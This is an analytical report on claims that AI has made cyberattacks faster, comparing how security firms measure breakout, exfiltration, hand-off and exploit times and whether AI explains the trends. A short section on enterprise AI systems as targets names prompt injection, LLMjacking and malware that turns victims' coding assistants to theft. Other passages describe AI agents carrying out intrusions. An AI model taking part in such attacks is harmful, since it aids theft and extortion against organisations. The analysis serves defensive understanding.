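# AI and the speed of cyberattacks, and enterprise AI systems as targets

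## What the claim says and how attack speed is measured

A cyberattack on a company happens in steps, from choosing a victim to stealing or destroying data, and the time between steps determines how long defenders have to react. Firms that investigate these attacks publish yearly reports on what they saw. In early 2026, some of them wrote that artificial intelligence had made attackers faster, and that attackers had begun to target the AI systems companies install for their own use.

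On 24 February, Adam Meyers, head of counter adversary operations at CrowdStrike, an American company that sells security software and investigates break-ins, said in one sentence that AI "is compressing the time between intent and execution" while "turning enterprise AI systems ..." (CrowdStrike, 2026). The foreword to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), published the same day, puts the first claim in the past tense, as something that had already happened in 2025. That month, the *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) from Palo Alto Networks, a competitor, made a similar but narrower claim: AI shortens the attack "from access to impact". By August, CrowdStrike (2026) was calling AI "a tool, target, and force multiplier" for attackers.

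Google-owned Mandiant was more cautious. In its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), it agreed that AI makes attackers more productive, but declined to call 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches. It wrote that most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. All three firms sell protection against fast attackers, so none is disinterested, though Mandiant's caution goes against its commercial interest.

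The interval between "intent and execution" is also longer than any that CrowdStrike measured. Meyers offered breakout time, which averaged 29 minutes in 2025, as the clearest sign of how intrusions had changed. Breakout time runs from initial access, when an attacker first gets into a network, to lateral movement, when the attacker moves from the first machine to another. It leaves out the time between deciding to attack and getting into the network.

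### The stages of an intrusion

The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods into fifteen "tactics", or aims, such as stealing passwords or hiding. Six broader stages are enough to follow the timing of an attack: choosing a target, reconnaissance, preparing tools, initial access, lateral movement, and theft or damage. Attackers skip stages, repeat them and take them out of order.

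AI could help at every stage of an attack, in two ways. A large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can write prose and code and follow instructions, can advise a person who then does the work, so the person's reading and typing still limit the speed. An AI agent is an LLM connected to tools such as a command line or a mailbox, so it can act, read the result and act again without waiting for a person.

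An attacker choosing a target weighs what the victim could pay against how hard it would be to break in. According to Palo Alto Networks, many ransomware groups, which lock or steal data and demand money, already seem to research their victims' finances before setting a ransom. An LLM could summarise a company's accounts for these groups, and an agent could assess and rank hundreds of companies.

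Reconnaissance is the collection of facts about the victim, such as employees' names, email addresses and the make of its internet-facing equipment. It also includes collecting passwords, because people tend to use the same ones for personal and business accounts, according to MITRE ATT&CK. An LLM could use this information to list whom to approach and under what pretext. An agent could also do the searching.

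The attacker then prepares tools, which may include malicious software, false identities or an exploit (a working method of abusing a flaw in a program). CrowdStrike found criminals using AI to invent job applicants and translate lures into Ukrainian. Exploit development lends itself to automation because a patch reveals the flaw it fixes. Attackers compare the old and new versions of the program, work out where the flaw was, and test ways to abuse it on machines that don't yet have the patch. Palo Alto Networks' investigators write that attackers are automating this process. It suits an AI agent because each test immediately shows whether the attempt worked.

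Attackers can gain initial access through a deceptive email or phone call, a stolen password or an exploit. An LLM could write the email in the victim's language and professional jargon, and an agent could try the same method against many companies and record where it worked.

The first machine an attacker breaks into rarely holds what they want, so they move to others on the network, a step called lateral movement. To do this, they have to learn the network's layout, collect more passwords and gain wider permissions. An LLM could explain an unfamiliar system or write a script for it. The ransomware group that CrowdStrike calls PUNK SPIDER ran AI-written scripts to extract passwords from backup software. An AI agent could issue a command, read the output and choose the next command without human input.

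The last stage is exfiltration, which means copying stolen data out of the network, or damage such as encrypting the victim's files. An LLM could pick the valuable documents out of thousands and draft the ransom demand, and an agent could bargain with several victims at once. In one extortion case, Palo Alto Networks' negotiators received replies so consistent in tone, grammar and speed that they suspected templates or AI.

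None of this is a new kind of attack. The October 2026 release of MITRE ATT&CK added techniques that use or target AI (*Updates*, 2026), but none of its fifteen tactics is specific to AI. CrowdStrike's analysts also judged that AI has so far mainly improved established methods.

### Clocks that start and stop at different events

Public reports use at least five measures of time, and an invented intrusion shows how they differ. On Monday 2 March at 09:00, an extortion group decides to attack a freight company. It studies the company for several days and asks a partner that specialises in breaking in to find a way in. On Monday 9 March at 10:00, the maker of the company's remote-access device announces a flaw and publishes a patch. On Wednesday 11 March at 16:00, unrelated criminals attack a hospital in the first known use of the flaw. On Thursday 12 March at 02:00, the partner enters the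 freight company through its unpatched device. The extortion group has access at 02:10, reaches a second machine at 02:40, and copies out the first customer files at 05:00. The company notices nothing until the ransom email arrives on Monday 16 March at 08:00.

| Measure | Starts | Stops | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-exploit | A flaw's disclosure or patch | First known use in an attack, on anyone | 2 days 6 hours |
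| Hand-off time | Initial access by one group | A second group has access | 10 minutes |
| Breakout time | Initial access | Lateral movement | 40 minutes |
| Time to exfiltration | Initial access | Data theft | 3 hours |
| Dwell time | Initial access | Someone detects the intruder | 4 days 6 hours |

Unlike the other measures, time-to-exploit describes a flaw rather than an intrusion. In the example, the measurement ended with an attack on a hospital, so the figure does not depend on what happened to the freight company. The figure is negative when attackers use a flaw before a patch exists. Such a flaw is called a zero-day, while one first attacked after it becomes public is called an n-day. The end point is also uncertain. Analysts at Google Cloud, who counted from the patch to the first observed exploitation, warned that the date of first use often stays secret and that earlier attacks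 have probably gone unnoticed. The true intervals are therefore likely to be shorter than the recorded ones.

Hand-off time depends heavily on how criminals do business with each other. A group that breaks in and then advertises the access on an underground market needs hours or days to find a buyer. A group with a standing partner can install the partner's software during the first infection, which reduces the hand-off to seconds and doesn't require AI. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes this process as automated in many cases.

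Dwell time depends as much on how alert defenders are as on how fast attackers move, and it sometimes ends because the attackers reveal themselves. In the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, 44% of victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers. A fall in dwell time can therefore mean better detection or quicker extortion.

In one case from CrowdStrike's report, even the simplest of these measures fits only loosely. A group that the company calls CHATTY SPIDER persuaded an employee of an American law firm to grant remote access to a workstation. Two minutes and 44 seconds later, the group started a file-transfer tool, which the firewall blocked. It switched to Google Drive and was moving data there from about the four-minute mark, and CrowdStrike's staff detected it before it had finished. This is the intrusion behind the foreword's statement that exfiltration began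 within four minutes. Palo Alto Networks measures exfiltration time up to "confirmed data theft", which could give a later time for the same events. The case has no breakout time, because this group takes what it can reach from the first machine and does not move to others. The group needed only persuasion by phone and ordinary office software, and CrowdStrike's account of the case does not mention AI.

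### The interval that nobody times

In the invented intrusion, 9 days and 17 hours pass between the decision to attack and the entry into the network, and the theft follows three hours later. If AI had halved the preparation time, the attack would have come almost five days sooner, but the four measures that start at initial access would not have changed. If breakout time had instead dropped from 40 minutes to 20, a threat report could state that attackers had doubled their speed, although they would have saved only 20 minutes in nearly ten days.

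The proportions are made up, and many real attacks involve almost no preparation aimed at a particular victim. Mandiant describes groups that infect whatever machines they can, in large numbers, and then sell or pass on the access. The group that does the serious damage may first learn of the victim after the break-in, so the moment of intent is hard even to define.

Victims and their investigators do not see the moment when an attacker forms the intent to attack, if there is one. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Gather Victim Network Information* (2025) cautions that much reconnaissance may happen out of the target's sight, and suggests looking for the attacker at later stages such as initial access. Palo Alto Networks acknowledges that much of the attackers' AI use takes place on their own machines, where its investigators cannot directly observe it. A company that hosts an AI model may see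 part of the preparation, because the attacker's requests pass through its servers, but it usually cannot see what then happens to the victim. No public statistic measures the time from intent to execution, so anyone who says that AI has shortened the whole interval is inferring it from evidence about parts of it.

The gap matters because AI may save the most time in the part that isn't measured. According to Mandiant, the productivity gains are especially in reconnaissance, social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and writing malware, nearly all of which happens before measurement starts. In its foreword, CrowdStrike conflates the two periods when it writes that AI sped up phishing and automated reconnaissance, "shortening the time from initial access to impact". Phishing, the sending of deceptive messages, is mostly a way to gain initial access, so faster phishing makes that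 access happen sooner but doesn't shorten what follows. CrowdStrike's claim holds only for reconnaissance done once the intruder is inside. AI can therefore save an attacker a week of preparation without changing breakout time, which can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Speed, scale and skill

The term "AI-accelerated attacks" often covers three different effects. AI may let an attacker complete a given step faster, let the same attacker run many attacks at once, or let people who previously lacked the skill carry out attacks. Palo Alto Networks describes all three under the headings of faster exploitation, parallel targeting and a lower barrier to entry.

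AI could speed up the steps of an attack, let one operator run many attacks at once, or bring in beginners, and each would affect the data differently. Faster steps should shorten the measured times. Running many attacks at once should raise the number of victims, and it might even lengthen each intrusion if one operator divides attention among fifty networks. An influx of beginners, who are slow, could raise average times even if AI helped every attacker. So a falling average is weaker evidence that AI is helping attackers than it seems, and a flat average is weaker evidence that it isn't.

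CrowdStrike's most quoted AI figure, an 89% increase in a year, measures the number of attacks. It counts attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", groups known to use AI, which is different from counting attacks in which AI was used. The company's press release blurred this difference by announcing that "AI-enabled attacks" had surged. ASIS International's *Attackers Increasingly Use AI To Target Trust, CrowdStrike Finds* (2026) then described the figure as a rise in attacks where the attackers had used AI. Neither description gives the duration of any attack.

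The firms partly disagree about how much AI helps unskilled attackers. Palo Alto Networks says AI lets more people carry out credible attacks with fewer mistakes. CrowdStrike's analysts observed that unskilled attackers often go wrong when they apply AI output because they cannot recognise the errors in it, and that groups with moderate resources probably gain the most. An anecdote from Palo Alto Networks fits either view. An unsophisticated attacker had stolen sensitive data but had no plan for the blackmail, and asked an LLM to write one. The LLM supplied a coherent plan with deadlines but no technical depth, and the attacker then filmed the threat in bed, visibly drunk, reading the text word for word off a screen.

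### What counts as an enterprise AI system

The second half of Meyers's sentence is about enterprise AI systems, meaning AI systems that a company runs, or connects to its own data and tools, for its work. The most familiar kind is the assistant that answers employees' questions from the company's mail and documents. Coding tools run on developers' machines, where they can read files and execute commands with the developer's permissions. Agent-building platforms such as Langflow let staff assemble AI agents with little programming. Model servers are computers that run a model and answer requests from other programs.

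The credentials and connectors that tie these together also belong in the definition. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI systems to outside tools and data. A thief with a stolen access key may be able to run expensive models at the victim's expense, which is called LLMjacking, or get into whatever mailbox or database the key opens.

"Target" can mean three things here. Attackers can break into the AI system itself, as criminals did when they used a flaw in Langflow to plant ransomware. They can plant text that makes the system follow their instructions, which is called prompt injection. Or they can get onto a machine by some other route and use the AI they find there. CrowdStrike's figure of more than 90 organisations with exploited AI tools refers to this third kind, in which malicious code already running on customers' systems used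 the coding tools there to help it steal. An intruder with an employee's password can do much the same by hand, by asking the company's assistant for network maps and administrators' manuals.

Malware that only poses as an AI product falls outside the definition. For example, criminals have disguised password-stealing programs as DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. CrowdStrike separates such cases from attacks on AI systems because they exploit only the public's curiosity.

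## What incident investigations show about intruders' speed

Firms that investigate break-ins published several figures for 2025 that show intruders working much faster than before. The figures are hard to compare because each firm studied its own clients and the firms timed different things. One measured how long intruders took to move to a second machine, another how long they took to steal data, and another how long one gang took to pass access to another. The firms also summarized their cases differently, using an average, the fastest quarter, or a median (the middle case when cases are ordered by length).

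### From the first machine to the second

CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes, published in February 2026, covers criminal intrusions during 2025 and excludes spies working for governments. It comes from companies whose systems CrowdStrike monitors, and the firm's summary and press release don't give the number of intrusions it is based on. The fastest intruder of the year took 27 seconds. The previous record was 51 seconds, according to Adam Meyers in CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* (2026). A record for the shortest time can only fall, and it is more likely to fall as a firm monitors more intrusions, so the average is the better guide to how attackers in general have changed.

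A year earlier the average was 48 minutes. CrowdStrike describes the change as "a 65% increase in speed". An intruder who needs 29 minutes instead of 48 works about 1.65 times as fast (48 ÷ 29), but the time itself fell by 19 minutes, or 40%. Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Analysis Paints Worsening Cybersecurity Picture* (2026) mistakenly reported a 65% reduction. That would be correct only if the 2024 average had been 83 minutes, which is close to CrowdStrike's figure for 2022.

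*How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy* (Palmer, 2026) gives the averages back to 2022. CrowdStrike measures breakout time until the attacker reaches a second machine. Palmer describes it as lasting until the attacker leaves with the data, which would make 29 minutes far more alarming than it is. The percentages below are calculated from the rounded averages, so the 66% here differs from CrowdStrike's 65%.

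| Year | Average breakout time | Cut in time on the year before | Gain in speed on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 84 minutes | | |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | 26% | 35% |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | 23% | 29% |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | 40% | 66% |

ChatGPT, which brought LLMs to a wide public, came out at the end of November 2022, but when attackers began to use such tools widely is a matter of judgement. The average fell by 55 minutes in total after 2022; it had fallen by 22 minutes by 2023 and by 36 by 2024. The share of the fall that came before wide use is 40% if wide use began in 2024, and about two-thirds if it began in 2025, the year for which CrowdStrike reported an 89% rise in attacks by groups using AI.

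The average fell faster in 2025. Between 2022 and 2024 it shrank by about a quarter each year, and at that rate it would have reached roughly 36 minutes in 2025. So about 12 of the 19 minutes cut that year fit the earlier trend, and about seven need another explanation. Three yearly points make a weak baseline, and AI may already have contributed a little to the earlier decline, but seven minutes is still a better estimate of what was new in 2025 than the full 19.

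CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) appeared in August and covers July 2025 to June 2026. The accompanying CrowdStrike press release included no new average breakout time. In November, Columbus (2026) reported in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* that the company was moving away from the measure.

### From entry to theft

Some of the quickest thefts, like the one at the law firm, never involve a second machine and so have no breakout time. A criminal group that CrowdStrike calls SNARKY SPIDER phones employees, takes over the single login that opens all of a company's online applications, and copies data from them. In one incident, it was stealing data less than five minutes after taking over the account.

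Unit 42, the investigations team at Palo Alto Networks, measures how long intruders take to steal data. Its 2026 figures come from more than 750 major incidents in over 50 countries between October 2024 and September 2025. The most widely repeated figure is 72 minutes from entry to exfiltration, down from 285 minutes a year earlier. Both numbers describe the fastest 25% of intrusions, according to the announcement carried in KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) uses the looser phrase "in the fastest cases". BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* (2026) omits the qualification and presents 72 minutes as the time that attackers need.

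The fastest quarter of cases became about four times as fast, which is a 75% cut in time. The figure doesn't measure changes in the other cases. If a firm had four cases, with thefts after 72 minutes, two days, a week and a month, the three slower times could all double the next year without changing the figure. The quarter is also drawn only from cases in which intruders stole data and investigators could date both the entry and the theft.

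Microsoft made the largest claim. In its yearly *Digital Defense Report*, dated 1 October 2026, it said AI had shortened data theft, the search for passwords and lateral movement from "days to minutes", according to Coker (2026) in *Microsoft*, an Infosecurity Magazine article. Coker gives no sample, average or starting figure for the claim. In the report's introduction, Microsoft (2026) uses the same phrase more broadly, to describe "the security cycle".

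Microsoft's "days to minutes" claim fits poorly with CrowdStrike's series, at least for lateral movement. Criminals in that data already needed only 84 minutes on average in 2022, so most of any drop from days to minutes happened before AI tools spread. Before the latest fall in Unit 42's figures, the fastest quarter of intruders were already stealing data within five hours. Microsoft may have had slower attackers or particular campaigns in mind, and its customers' experience may differ. But it gives no number for either the "days" or the "minutes", so the phrase is its investigators' impression rather than a measurement.

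### Faster hand-offs and longer stays

The steepest fall is in Mandiant's data, where the median hand-off time dropped from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from more than 500,000 hours spent investigating targeted attacks that year.

Mandiant's explanation is that more groups now install a regular partner's tools during the first infection, which it calls pre-staging, instead of selling the access later. This explanation doesn't involve AI. Mandiant also reported that the share of ransomware attacks that began with another group's earlier break-in doubled in a year, from 15% to 30%.

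The 22 seconds cover only the time until the second group has a way in. Mandiant notes that this group can then use it "on their own timeline". It might start work within a minute or wait a week, so ransomware doesn't necessarily arrive eight hours sooner. But defenders have lost the period when the access was still for sale, during which removing a minor infection would have left the buyer with nothing.

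Over the same year, the median time that intruders in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed, known as dwell time, rose to 14 days from 11 in 2024. This is probably because the mix of intruders changed. Espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups that Mandiant observed, while financially motivated ones fell from 55% to 41%. Spies want to stay hidden, and so do North Korean IT workers, who get themselves hired under false identities. Median dwell time was 122 days for espionage and also for the North Korean workers. Criminals may well have become quicker even though the overall median rose, because that median depends mostly on how many of each kind of attacker there were.

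AI helps the North Korean workers stay in their jobs longer, so its benefit to intruders isn't always speed. CrowdStrike lists FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, its name for the group behind many of these workers, among the leading users of AI. The group's members generate false personas with AI and use AI coding assistants to do the job well enough to keep it.

### Opposite trends in phishing

Microsoft and Mandiant report opposite trends in how often intruders got in through phishing. In Microsoft's data, phishing rose from 7% of incidents to 23%, and Coker says AI-written messages are probably part of the reason. In Mandiant's investigations, email phishing fell from 14% of intrusions to 6%.

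Timing could explain part of the difference. Mandiant compares calendar year 2025 with 2024, while Microsoft compares the year ending in June 2026 with the year before, so their latest periods overlap only in the second half of 2025. A surge of phishing in early 2026 would appear in Microsoft's figures but not in Mandiant's. There are signs of such a surge. CrowdStrike detected twice as many voice-phishing intrusions in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months. Monthly attempts at device code phishing, in which the victim enters an attacker's code on a genuine login page, rose fifteenfold.

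The labels also differ. Mandiant's 6% is for email alone, and it counts voice phishing separately, at 11%. In Microsoft's figures, as Coker gives them, "social engineering overall" fell from 15% to 7% while phishing rose from 7% to 23%, so Microsoft must count phishing separately from social engineering. Together, the two categories rose from 22% to 30%. That eight-point increase is half of the rise in phishing, and the other half could be cases that moved from one label to the other.

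Even the 22% is uncertain. Microsoft reported in its 2025 edition that its incident response team traced 28% of breaches to phishing or social engineering. Compared with that figure, 30% is hardly a rise. The response team and the company's wider monitoring cover different victims, and the choice between them affects the comparison more than a year of change in the attackers does.

Microsoft and Mandiant also draw on different sets of organizations. Companies tend to hire Mandiant after a serious break-in, often one that got past good email filters. Mandiant contrasts email phishing with live phone calls, which automated controls struggle to stop. Microsoft (2026) draws on "millions of organizations", many of which presumably have weaker filters. Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025) reports that 54% of AI-automated phishing emails get a click,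 compared with 12% of ordinary ones, but that filters are equally likely to block either. If so, AI would raise phishing's share mainly among victims whose filters let the messages through.

Mandiant may also undercount phishing because it lists an earlier break-in by another group as a separate way in. When one group infects a machine through a deceptive email and passes it to a ransomware gang, Mandiant may classify the gang's attack under the earlier break-in instead of phishing.

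The firms agree more closely about attacks on software flaws. In Microsoft's data, the share of incidents that began with an attack on an internet-facing application rose from 15% to 24%. In Mandiant's data, exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running, at 32%. Coker calls a link to AI-assisted flaw-finding likely, but the six-year run in Mandiant's data started well before attackers had such help.

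### Whether AI is the cause

In its February press release, CrowdStrike linked the fall in breakout time to AI with the phrase "As AI accelerated attacks". When reporters asked Meyers why attackers had become so fast, he mostly gave other reasons. He told Palmer that for the past 18 months criminals had been "logging in rather than hacking in". An intruder with a working password already has an employee's access and can skip the slow work of planting malware and gaining wider permissions. Meyers also told CyberScoop that attackers slip through the gaps between cloud services, login systems and unmanaged devices.

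The other firms' findings fit that account. Palo Alto Networks found that weaknesses in how companies manage logins and permissions played a material part in nearly 90% of the cases it investigated, and that misconfigured systems or gaps in security coverage helped the attacker in over 90%. Microsoft, as quoted by Coker, wrote that most of what its own testers exploit in login systems "has nothing to do with AI". In its view, the problem is that too many accounts have too much access all the time.

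Attackers' goals have also changed. Palo Alto Networks reports that extortion by encrypting files declined 15% in a year as more gangs skipped encryption and went straight to stealing data. A gang that puts theft first will reach exfiltration sooner, even with the same tools and skills.

Better defence could also lower the average breakout time, because an intrusion has a breakout time only if the intruder reaches a second machine. Suppose five intruders would need 10, 30, 47, 63 and 90 minutes, an average of 48. If defenders learn to evict every intruder within an hour, the two slowest drop out of the data and the average falls to 29 minutes, although nobody has sped up. These invented times are chosen to match CrowdStrike's two averages, and the real effect may be much smaller. But some victims have become better at noticing intruders. Mandiant's clients were the first to detect 52% of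 intrusions in 2025, up from 43% in 2024.

A few slow cases can also raise an average considerably. One intruder who takes ten hours adds about six minutes to the average of a hundred cases. If two or three such cases disappear the next year, the average drops even though the typical attack is no faster. Reporting the median breakout time alongside the average would help rule this out.

The 89% figure counts every attack by groups known to use AI and does not measure how long the attacks took. One large group can also dominate it. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's activity doubled in 2025, according to CrowdStrike. If that group had accounted for half of the AI-using groups' attacks in 2024, its growth alone would have produced a 50% rise. CrowdStrike's summary does not give the group's share, but it was probably large, because the group was responsible for 44% of all intrusions against technology companies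 in CrowdStrike's data for the year to June 2026. The summary also charts AI threats by stage of attack, with increases of 16% to 134%. These figures, too, count incidents and do not measure how long they took.

CrowdStrike counted only about 4% more intrusions in the year to June 2026, after a 27% rise the year before. The total should be climbing faster if AI lets attackers run many more intrusions at once. CrowdStrike had also begun to count automated attacks, while earlier editions covered only those carried out by hand. That wider scope should have pushed the number up, unless the company recounted the earlier year in the same way. CrowdStrike's explanation is that attackers are putting more time into complex campaigns and less into crude mass attempts. That may be right, but it makes the 89% figure look more like growth among certain groups than a general surge.

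Another of CrowdStrike's August figures concerns "detection leads", the signals that its software passes on for closer examination. According to the company's press release, leads triggered by AI agents grew at 2.5 times the rate of those triggered by humans. A lead is only weak evidence of an attack. The company handles 14 million leads a day and sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year, roughly one for every 140,000 leads. Employees' legitimate coding agents might trigger many of the rest.

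All four firms profit from alarm about speed. Palo Alto Networks recommends AI that can contain threats "at machine speed", and Microsoft recommends investment in AI-based defences. There is no sign that any of them invented its numbers. Their commercial interest is more likely to influence which number they put in the headline, for example the fastest quarter of cases instead of the median, or a 65% gain in speed instead of a 40% cut in time, and which cause they mention alongside it. In December, Jones (2026) reported in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* that Palo Alto Networks' researchers had warned that security teams will need structural changes to handle the workload. The company sells that kind of help, though it is also well placed to see the demand.

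The firms could fairly reply that these rival causes don't rule out a role for AI. Attackers often steal passwords by sending a convincing message, which an LLM can write. An intruder who logs in still has to find out what the account can reach, and a script can do that faster than a person. CrowdStrike's threat hunters regularly find commands and scripts that an LLM probably wrote, and they judge that these let some attackers reach their objectives faster than before. They also say that less skilled attackers now produce fairly robust scripts. This is expert judgement without timing data, but it comes from people who read attackers' commands every day.

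They could add that the most sceptical verdict may already be out of date. Mandiant declined to call 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, but its cases ended in December 2025, while Microsoft's evidence runs to June 2026. Columbus describes an October report from CrowdStrike whose four AI-assisted attackers were active between May and August. In one of those intrusions, an AI agent switched to a new approach 29 seconds after the victim's defences blocked its first. AI models improved a great deal over those months, so AI could matter now even if it hardly mattered in 2025. The 29-minute figure is also relevant to a company working out how quickly its staff must respond, whether or not AI is the cause.

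A direct test would compare intrusions with and without signs of AI from the same year and with the same method of entry. The published averages combine the two groups, and even the firms would find it difficult to separate them. Columbus reports that CrowdStrike could watch the agents at work only because all four attackers had left their tools in folders open to the internet. If the attackers had locked those folders, investigators might well have attributed the same intrusions to ordinary human attackers.

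## What vulnerability records show about the time from disclosure to attack

Breakout and exfiltration times are measured from a point when the attacker is already inside the network. Vulnerability records cover some of the time before that. Most known flaws have a dated entry in the CVE catalogue and a dated patch, and for the small minority that attackers use, someone usually records the date of the first known attack. Researchers use these dates to calculate the time-to-exploit of each attacked flaw, then average the results over a given period. The average therefore excludes flaws that nobody attacked.

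Google and Mandiant publish the best-known series on the average time from disclosure to attack. The average was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant's studies of the years in between gave 44 days for 2020 and early 2021, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and five days for 2023. The average therefore fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, but 58 of those days came by 2023, when LLMs were still of little use for building exploits, so AI can hardly explain more than the remaining 12.

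### How a few zero-days make the average negative

An average of −7 days sounds as if attackers usually strike before the patch. They needn't. Suppose that attackers used five flaws in a year:

| Flaw | Type | First known attack, counted from the patch |
|---|---|---|
| A | Zero-day | 115 days before |
| B | Zero-day | 52 days before |
| C | N-day | 10 days after |
| D | N-day | 37 days after |
| E | N-day | 85 days after |

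The average for the five is 7 days before the patch, but the median is 10 days after it, and the three n-days alone average 44 days after it. A company that installed every patch within a week would have escaped C, D and E, but it would have been exposed to A and B until their patches came out.

A single date can change the average. If investigators learned that the first attack on A came 35 days earlier than they had thought, the average would fall from −7 to −14 days, even though no attacker had become faster.

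Zero-days also have a large effect on the real data. Help Net Security reports that the three flaws attackers used most often in Mandiant's 2025 cases were all zero-days, in server software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. At least two groups exploited the Microsoft flaw before the patch, and three more did afterwards. The later victims could have patched in time, but the series counts only the first attack, so the flaw is recorded with a negative number.

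The number of zero-days hasn't climbed steadily either. Google Cloud counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The yearly count therefore fell slightly while the average went from five days to −7. Attackers may have used their zero-days for longer before anyone noticed, or investigators may have become better at finding the earliest attack. Faster attacks on n-days would also lower the average, but the average alone can't show which of these happened.

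### Why the other figures disagree

Other published figures for time-to-exploit differ mainly in which flaws they include. Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, gives an average of 44 days for n-days. As the example shows, the same set of flaws can have an n-day average of 44 days and an overall average of −7 days. Claw Times, a news site, mistakenly attributes the 44-day figure to Mandiant's 2026 report. The two are easy to confuse because Mandiant once published an average of 44 days too, but for attacks around 2020.

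In April 2025 VulnCheck, an American company that tracks exploited flaws, reported that it had found first evidence of exploitation for 159 flaws in the first quarter. Attackers had used 45 of them (28.3%) within a day of disclosure, including any attacked before disclosure. AlgeriaTech gives the same percentage, but credits it to Mandiant and presents it as a share of all CVEs. The figure must instead be a share of exploited flaws. The CVE catalogue gained roughly 48,000 entries in 2025, so 28.3% of them would be more than 13,000 flaws attacked within a day, whereas VulnCheck knew of 884 that attackers used in the whole year.

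VulnCheck's full-year figures are more useful for judging a trend. The first known attack came on or before the day of disclosure for about a quarter of the exploited flaws in 2024 and nearly a third in 2025. This is a real but modest shift towards earlier attacks, and most exploited flaws still had no known attack until after disclosure day.

Some sources also cite an average of about 10 hours, and Microsoft has put the time at "well below 24 hours". Both figures could be consistent with the others if they cover only the flaws that attackers target immediately, or if they measure the time until somebody has a working exploit, which may be long before an attack. Without knowing which explanation applies, a company can't treat either figure as the time it has to patch.

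### What a patch gives away

Attackers can find the flaw that a patch fixes by comparing the program before and after the patch. This takes almost no effort with open-source software, because the maintainers publish the lines they changed. With commercial software, attackers have only the two compiled versions. Specialised tools match up the parts of these versions and mark those that differ.

Reading the update used to be the slow part of turning it into an attack. An update may change hundreds of places in a program, mostly for reasons unrelated to security, and an expert had to find the one that fixed the flaw, which might be a new check on the length of some incoming data. From that check, the expert could infer what might go wrong without it, then look for a way to reach that part of the program from outside. Even if software makers leave the flaw out of their release notes, anyone who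 has both versions can compare them to see what changed.

An LLM can read the changed code in minutes, explain what each change does and pick out those that look like security fixes. An attacker can also have it check every new patch, while a human expert would have to choose a few. Faster attacks on n-days are therefore the effect one would most expect from AI. But building an exploit that works reliably on other people's servers is harder, and for some flaws it is by far the longest step.

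### Google's count for 2026

Google's researchers looked for this effect in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September and covering January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. Attacks rose as well:

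| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws, total | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited flaws, monthly average | 10.5 | 18 |
| Exploited zero-days, monthly average | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk, total | 28 | 75 |

The monthly average of exploited flaws rose by about 70%. A subheading in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives the growth as "almost 100%", which doesn't match the averages in the same article.

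Google attributes most of the growth to n-days. Subtracting the zero-days from the totals leaves roughly three n-days a month in 2025 and seven in 2026, so n-days account for a little over half of the increase. The 2026 zero-day average also depends a good deal on one month. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports 22 zero-days in August. Without that month, the 2026 average would be between nine and ten a month, not far above the 2025 level. August could be the start of a sustained increase or an unusual month.

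Attackers exploited about two high-risk flaws a month in 2025 and more than nine a month in 2026. They exploited 8.25 other flaws a month in both periods (99 in twelve months, then 66 in eight). High-risk flaws therefore account for the whole increase, although they make up only 3% of disclosures. Kelli Vanderlee, one of the analysts, explained that the rating means attackers can exploit the flaw reliably, usually on a wide scale, and without a major obstacle. Attackers with better tools for studying patches might well start with such flaws. However, if Google's analysts sometimes raise a rating after seeing an attack, part of the pattern would exist because attacks affect the ratings.

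Google measured AI's role only in discovering flaws. It labelled some as "likely" found by AI, but it acknowledges that this misses many, because CVE records have no standard tag for AI and cloud providers often fix such flaws without requesting an entry. There is no equivalent count of attackers' use of AI. The researchers wrote that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of both discovery and exploitation, but about n-days they wrote only that "it is possible" that attackers find LLMs more efficient for analysing patches. Both statements appear in *Google* (Greig, 2026), an article in The Record. The second fits the evidence better. Attacks on n-days rose while AI tools improved, and the proposed mechanism is plausible, but nobody has shown how many of those attacks involved AI.

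High-risk disclosures also grew, from 131 in January to 350 in August. Google attributes the increase to more affected vendors and to vendors that publish many fixes at once. Greig, citing the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that annual submissions to the US government's vulnerability database had already risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025.

Half of the flaws that Google credits to AI allow remote code execution, meaning that an attacker can run programs on the victim's machine from outside, compared with 26% of the others. Google rates 58% of the AI-credited flaws as medium-risk and 39% as low-risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. It rates about 3% of each group above medium, so the AI-credited group has a smaller share of low-risk flaws but no larger a share of the most dangerous ones. Google attributes the difference largely to research programmes that set AI agents to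 work on critical infrastructure, where a flaw is more likely to matter.

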